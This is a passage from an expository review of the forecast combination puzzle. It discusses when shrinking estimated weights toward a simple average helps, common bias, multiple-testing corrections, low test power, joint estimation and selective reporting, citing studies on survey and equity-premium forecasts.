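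A forecaster can check the condition by averaging aₜ(aₜ − uₜ) over recent periods that weren't used to set the weights. A positive average favours some use of the old weights, and a negative one favours equal weights. If the errors are normal and independent, the reversal in the third row takes about 15 periods to reach two standard errors. The smaller advantage in the second row takes about 104 periods, or 26 years of quarterly data. Short windows and discounting speed up the response to a break, but they can't prevent the first losses after it.

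Past accuracy can be a very poor guide to choosing among forecasts of share returns. Yin and Procasky, in *Robust Forecast Combination for Elusive Return Predictability*, combined 14 single-predictor forecasts of the monthly US equity premium from 1957 to 2017. The simple average had a squared error 2.84% below that of a constant forecast. Using only the forecast with the best past record gave an error 7.97% above that of the constant forecast, and beat the simple average in just one of five subperiods. Either the ranking kept changing or the best records were mostly luck, and both are reasons to stay close to equal weights.

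### Equal weights that are already close to the best

A penalty that pulls the weights toward equality can't gain much over the simple average when the simple average is nearly optimal. To find out how often that happens, Elliott and Liao drew correlation matrices at random. They gave the forecasters equal error variances and allowed no negative correlations or negative optimal weights, which roughly matches the US survey. They also added a common shock as large as each forecaster's own noise. In the vast majority of draws, the simple average was less than 5% worse than the optimum.

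With seven forecasts, estimating the weights raises mean squared error by about 6% with 100 past periods and 3% with 200. Nearly all the potential gains were below 6%, and 90% were below 3%. Elliott and Liao then simulated the whole procedure with 100 past periods. The table gives mean squared errors for three of their designs, each with seven forecasts.

| Design | True optimal weights | Estimated weights | Simple average | Estimated weights shrunk toward equality | Best past subset, averaged |
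|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.426 | 1.464 |
| Random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.464 | 1.465 |
| Two independent forecasts and five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.689 | 1.528 |

In the first row, shrinkage greatly improves on the estimated weights but only matches the simple average. The formula for the best mixture implies an error of about 1.422, so even a perfect choice of s would improve on the simple average by only 0.3%.

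One sign of this situation is that the largest available λ keeps performing best in validation, as it did for egalitarian ridge when Diebold and Shin picked λ with hindsight. Another is that each forecast's error has a similar covariance with the error of the simple average. The forecaster should check these covariances on data not used to estimate the weights, because a short sample makes them look more different than they are.

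### A poor target

The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. Two of the seven forecasts have independent errors. Each of the other five has an error equal to the average of those two errors plus extra noise, most of it common to all five. The best combination averages the two independent forecasts and ignores the rest. Equal weighting gives five sevenths of the weight to what is nearly a single forecast.

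Here shrinking the weights toward equality gave an error of 1.689, against 1.596 for the estimated weights without shrinkage. The target was poor and the penalty was too strong, a combination that makes a poor target most damaging. The errors imply that the rule moved the weights more than nine tenths of the way to equality, when the best share was about a third. Shrinking by a third would have given an error of about 1.57, slightly better than no shrinkage.

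Past accuracy would not reveal the problem, because all seven forecasts have the same error variance. Weights based on each forecast's own record performed exactly like the simple average. The warning sign is a cluster of forecasts whose errors are much more correlated with one another than with the rest. Elliott and Liao consider this design extreme, arguing that people would notice near-identical forecasts and leave them out. It is more plausible for a pool of statistical models, where an analyst can easily add five versions of the same regression.

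Equal weights are also a poor target when several forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1, eight have variances of 9, and all the errors are uncorrelated. The simple average has an error variance of 0.74, while averaging the two good forecasts gives 0.50. Past records help in this case. If the average forecast of those who ranked highest in one period clearly beats the whole group's average in the next period, the target should exclude the others or give them less weight.

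### Long records and few forecasts

A penalty reduces the noise in the weights, so it helps little when there is little noise. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated forecasts with variances of 1 and 4, estimating the one free weight from 200 stable periods raises the expected squared error only from 0.800 to 0.804. The best share s is less than 1%. Always moving the weights halfway to equality would give an error of about 0.91, 14% worse than no shrinkage.

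A ridge penalty is safer than a fixed share in this respect. The squared gaps between these two forecasts add up to about 1,000 over 200 periods, so an egalitarian penalty of λ = 5 moves the weights only 1% of the way to equality. With 20 periods, the same λ would move them about 9%. The penalty has less effect as the record grows, provided the criterion sums the squared errors rather than averaging them.

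For K forecasts and T periods, a quick check is the ratio (K − 1)/(T − K), which is the proportional loss in accuracy from estimating the weights when errors are normal. If it is well below 1%, even eliminating the loss would be hard to notice. However, T should be the effective number of periods, which is smaller when the data overlap or have heavy tails, and 200 periods that span a break should not be treated as one stable record.

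### A bias that every forecast shares

If every forecaster predicts inflation one point too low on average, any combination with weights that sum to one will also be one point too low on average, whatever the penalty. The shared bias also makes the estimated weights noisier. In a regression without a constant, a one-point bias has the same effect on the weights as a common shock with variance 1.

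In the earlier calm example, with ten forecasts and 40 past periods, this bias raises the simple average's expected squared error from 0.75 to 1.75. The best mixture lowers that error only to 1.66, while subtracting the simple average's mean past error from its forecast lowers it to about 0.77. Correcting the bias therefore reduces the expected squared error by about ten times as much as choosing the weights well.

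The sign of bias is an average past error more than about two standard errors from zero, with the standard error adjusted for overlapping forecasts. Zou and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to include a constant in the weighting regression. This makes the combined errors average exactly zero over the estimation window, but not necessarily on new data. If the forecasters switch from one point too low to one point too high, the correction doubles the bias to two points, and the expected squared error rises to about 4.8.

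*Corrected Forecast Combinations* splits the combined forecast's error into a part that is predictable when the forecast is made and a part that is not, then corrects for the predictable part. In tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, including the financial crisis and the pandemic, a partial correction to the mean forecast, with a coefficient of about 0.5, was a robust starting point and often improved accuracy materially. Correction also made some poorly performing combinations with estimated optimal weights competitive. Some of the error that seems to come from the weights may therefore be predictable error that no choice of weights could remove.

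### What survives on the European survey

These conditions might make a method fail on new data, but the reported gain may also never have been real. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Combining expert forecasts*, using the European Central Bank's survey. They compared the simple average with trimmed means, combinations based on principal components, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. Only a few methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, while the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

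Because they had tried many methods, they also applied Halbert White's reality check, which tests whether the best of a whole group of methods is really better than the benchmark:

1. For each method and period, record how much lower its loss is than the simple average's.
2. Subtract each method's average gain, so that no method has a real advantage in the adjusted data.
3. Resample blocks of periods, using the same blocks for every method, and note the largest average gain.
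4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these largest gains that are at least as big as the best gain in the actual data.

The adjustment matters because if 20 methods are no better than the simple average and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass an ordinary 5% test. The real chance is lower because combination methods usually give similar forecasts, and resampling all the methods together accounts for this similarity.

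Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010), in *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, reported that the gain for inflation appeared significant even after they controlled for the number of methods. In the 2013 version of the study, however, they warned against assuming that any of the improvements would persist. The inflation result is therefore promising, but it covers one variable in one survey and is weak support for preferring complex weights in general.

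### Why tests rarely settle the question

A test that finds no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. Suppose the optimal weights on two forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75, the optimal combination has an error variance of 1, and the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 0.2. Equal weights then give an error variance of 1 + 0.25² × 0.2 = 1.0125. The optimal weights are far from equal, yet they reduce the error variance by only about 1.2%.

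With normal errors, the difference in squared error between the two combinations has a standard deviation of about 0.22 per period. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level would need about 870 evaluation periods to have a 50% chance of detecting the gain. If the best weights were half as far from equal weights, the test would need about four times as many periods, because the gain shrinks with the square of that distance, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to it. A penalty moves the weights closer to equal, so penalised weights are even harder to distinguish from the simple average.

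In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) make low power central to their explanation. They trace the low power to the usual two-step procedure, in which the analyst fits each forecasting model separately and then estimates the weights with the models held fixed. The expected loss is flat at the best weights, so small errors in the weights hardly change it. Most of the uncertainty in the combination's performance therefore comes from the models' parameters, and this uncertainty gives no information about which weights are better.

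In their simulations, the analyst used half of each sample to fit the models and weights and the other half to test them. When the best weight was 0.25, the standard test rejected equal weights less than half the time in every sample of under 1,000 observations. They also prove in general that, in large samples, the test cannot detect a distance between two sets of weights that shrinks faster than 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of observations. Estimated weights typically come much closer to their target, within about 1/T^(1/2). With 10,000 observations, these figures are 0.1 and 0.01, apart from constants that depend on the series.

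The theorem seems to require that the test's standard error does not shrink as the two sets of weights converge. It does shrink in the two-forecast example, so a test that uses the standard deviation of the actual loss differences should lose power more slowly. But power is still low at sample sizes common in economics.

Frazier and colleagues partly remedy this with a critical value simulated to suit the two-step procedure. Under squared error, when the best weights were slightly unequal, it raised the rejection rate from 1% to 15% with 1,000 observations and from 1% to 65% with 5,000, a length few surveys will ever reach.

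Low power explains why researchers rarely find that estimated weights are significantly better, but not why the simple average so often has the lower measured error. Equal weights did better in about half of Elliott and Liao's survey groups. A weak test can't produce that result, but estimation error and small potential gains can.

### Fitting the models and weights together

Frazier and colleagues argue that an analyst can avoid the puzzle by estimating the model parameters and the weights in one step. They tested this on daily S&P 500 returns, using two models of changing volatility. They fitted the combinations to 1990–2004 and evaluated them on 2005–2019, with nearly 3,800 trading days in each period. The average log score, where higher is better, was 3.3481 with equal weights, 3.3459 with separately estimated weights and 3.3596 with joint estimation. Joint estimation scored significantly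 better than equal weights (p < 0.001), and the density it gave to the actual return was about 1.2% higher on average.

These scores are probably from the test years, although the paper describes them as coming from the training years. Weights chosen to maximise the training score can't do worse than equal weights in the training years, and test-year scores would agree with the reported significance tests.

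The point-forecast simulation is weaker evidence for joint estimation. The series depends on its last two values, and each model uses only one of them. Fitting both models and the weight together amounts to regressing the series on both values, which is the true model, so joint estimation was bound to do better with enough data. Joint estimation is also impossible for surveys, because nobody can re-estimate the forecasters. It also adds parameters to a problem that often has too many already.

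### Selective reporting

A researcher who compares combination methods must choose the methods, the penalty grid, the estimation window, the series, the horizon and the dates of the test. If the published result is the best of many, it will exaggerate the true gain even when every calculation is correct. Suppose ten methods each have a true gain of 2%, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 10% in the original test but only 2% on new data.

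Low power makes the exaggeration worse. In the two-forecast example with 100 evaluation periods, a measured gain must reach about 3.7%, roughly three times the true gain, to be significant at the 5% level. That would happen only about 14% of the time. If researchers publish only significant results, every published gain for this pair will be at least roughly three times the true one.

The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of method. Yin and Procasky also tested a ridge regression on the 14 predictors themselves, which penalises the coefficients of one model rather than the combination weights. Its squared error was 3.58% below that of a constant forecast in 1969–1980 and 0.24% above it in 1993–2004. The simple average of the single-predictor forecasts beat the constant forecast in all five subperiods, by 0.19% to 5.45%. A study of either period alone would have been misleading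 about how reliable ridge was. The two-stage rule for share returns had the same problem, as its best data split gave a gain several times the typical one.

A study should report every method and split tried, choose λ without using the test data, and use the simple average as a benchmark. The most convincing evidence is a result on data that became available after the authors had fixed the method. A gain that appears at only one horizon or window length is more likely to be luck, unless the authors predicted that pattern.

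### Replies from defenders of estimated weights

Supporters of estimated weights accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion that a forecaster should always use the simple average. One reply is that studies often use a method for the wrong task. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* distinguishes combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best individual forecast without knowing which it is, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat all the individual forecasts. A method that quickly concentrates weight on one forecast suits adaptation. When the gain comes from cancelling errors across several forecasts, the same method will look poor and the simple average will appear unbeatable.

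Others blame weights that are too loosely constrained or records that are too short. They can cite Conflitti and colleagues, who used simplex weights on the European survey, and Lee and Lee, who found significant gains with a long estimation window, although few surveys offer 40 years of monthly forecasts.

Elliott and Liao's own simulations also give the defenders some support. When they allowed optimal weights to be negative, estimated weights beat the simple average by about 5% with seven forecasts and 100 periods (second row of their table). The study's case for averaging therefore depends on real forecasters' optimal weights being mostly non-negative. This is hard to verify because short records make estimated weights too noisy to show reliably whether a negative weight is real.

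*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* proposes a compromise that spares the forecaster from settling the dispute in advance. Its multi-level method treats the simple average as a candidate forecast alongside combinations designed for adaptation and for improvement, and weights the candidates by their performance. In simulations and tests on real data, this avoided most of the loss of accuracy from estimation error. It works for much the same reason as shrinkage toward equal weights: the simple average keeps a large share of the weight unless another combination outperforms it. After a sudden break, though, the method still needs new errors to determine which candidate to favour.
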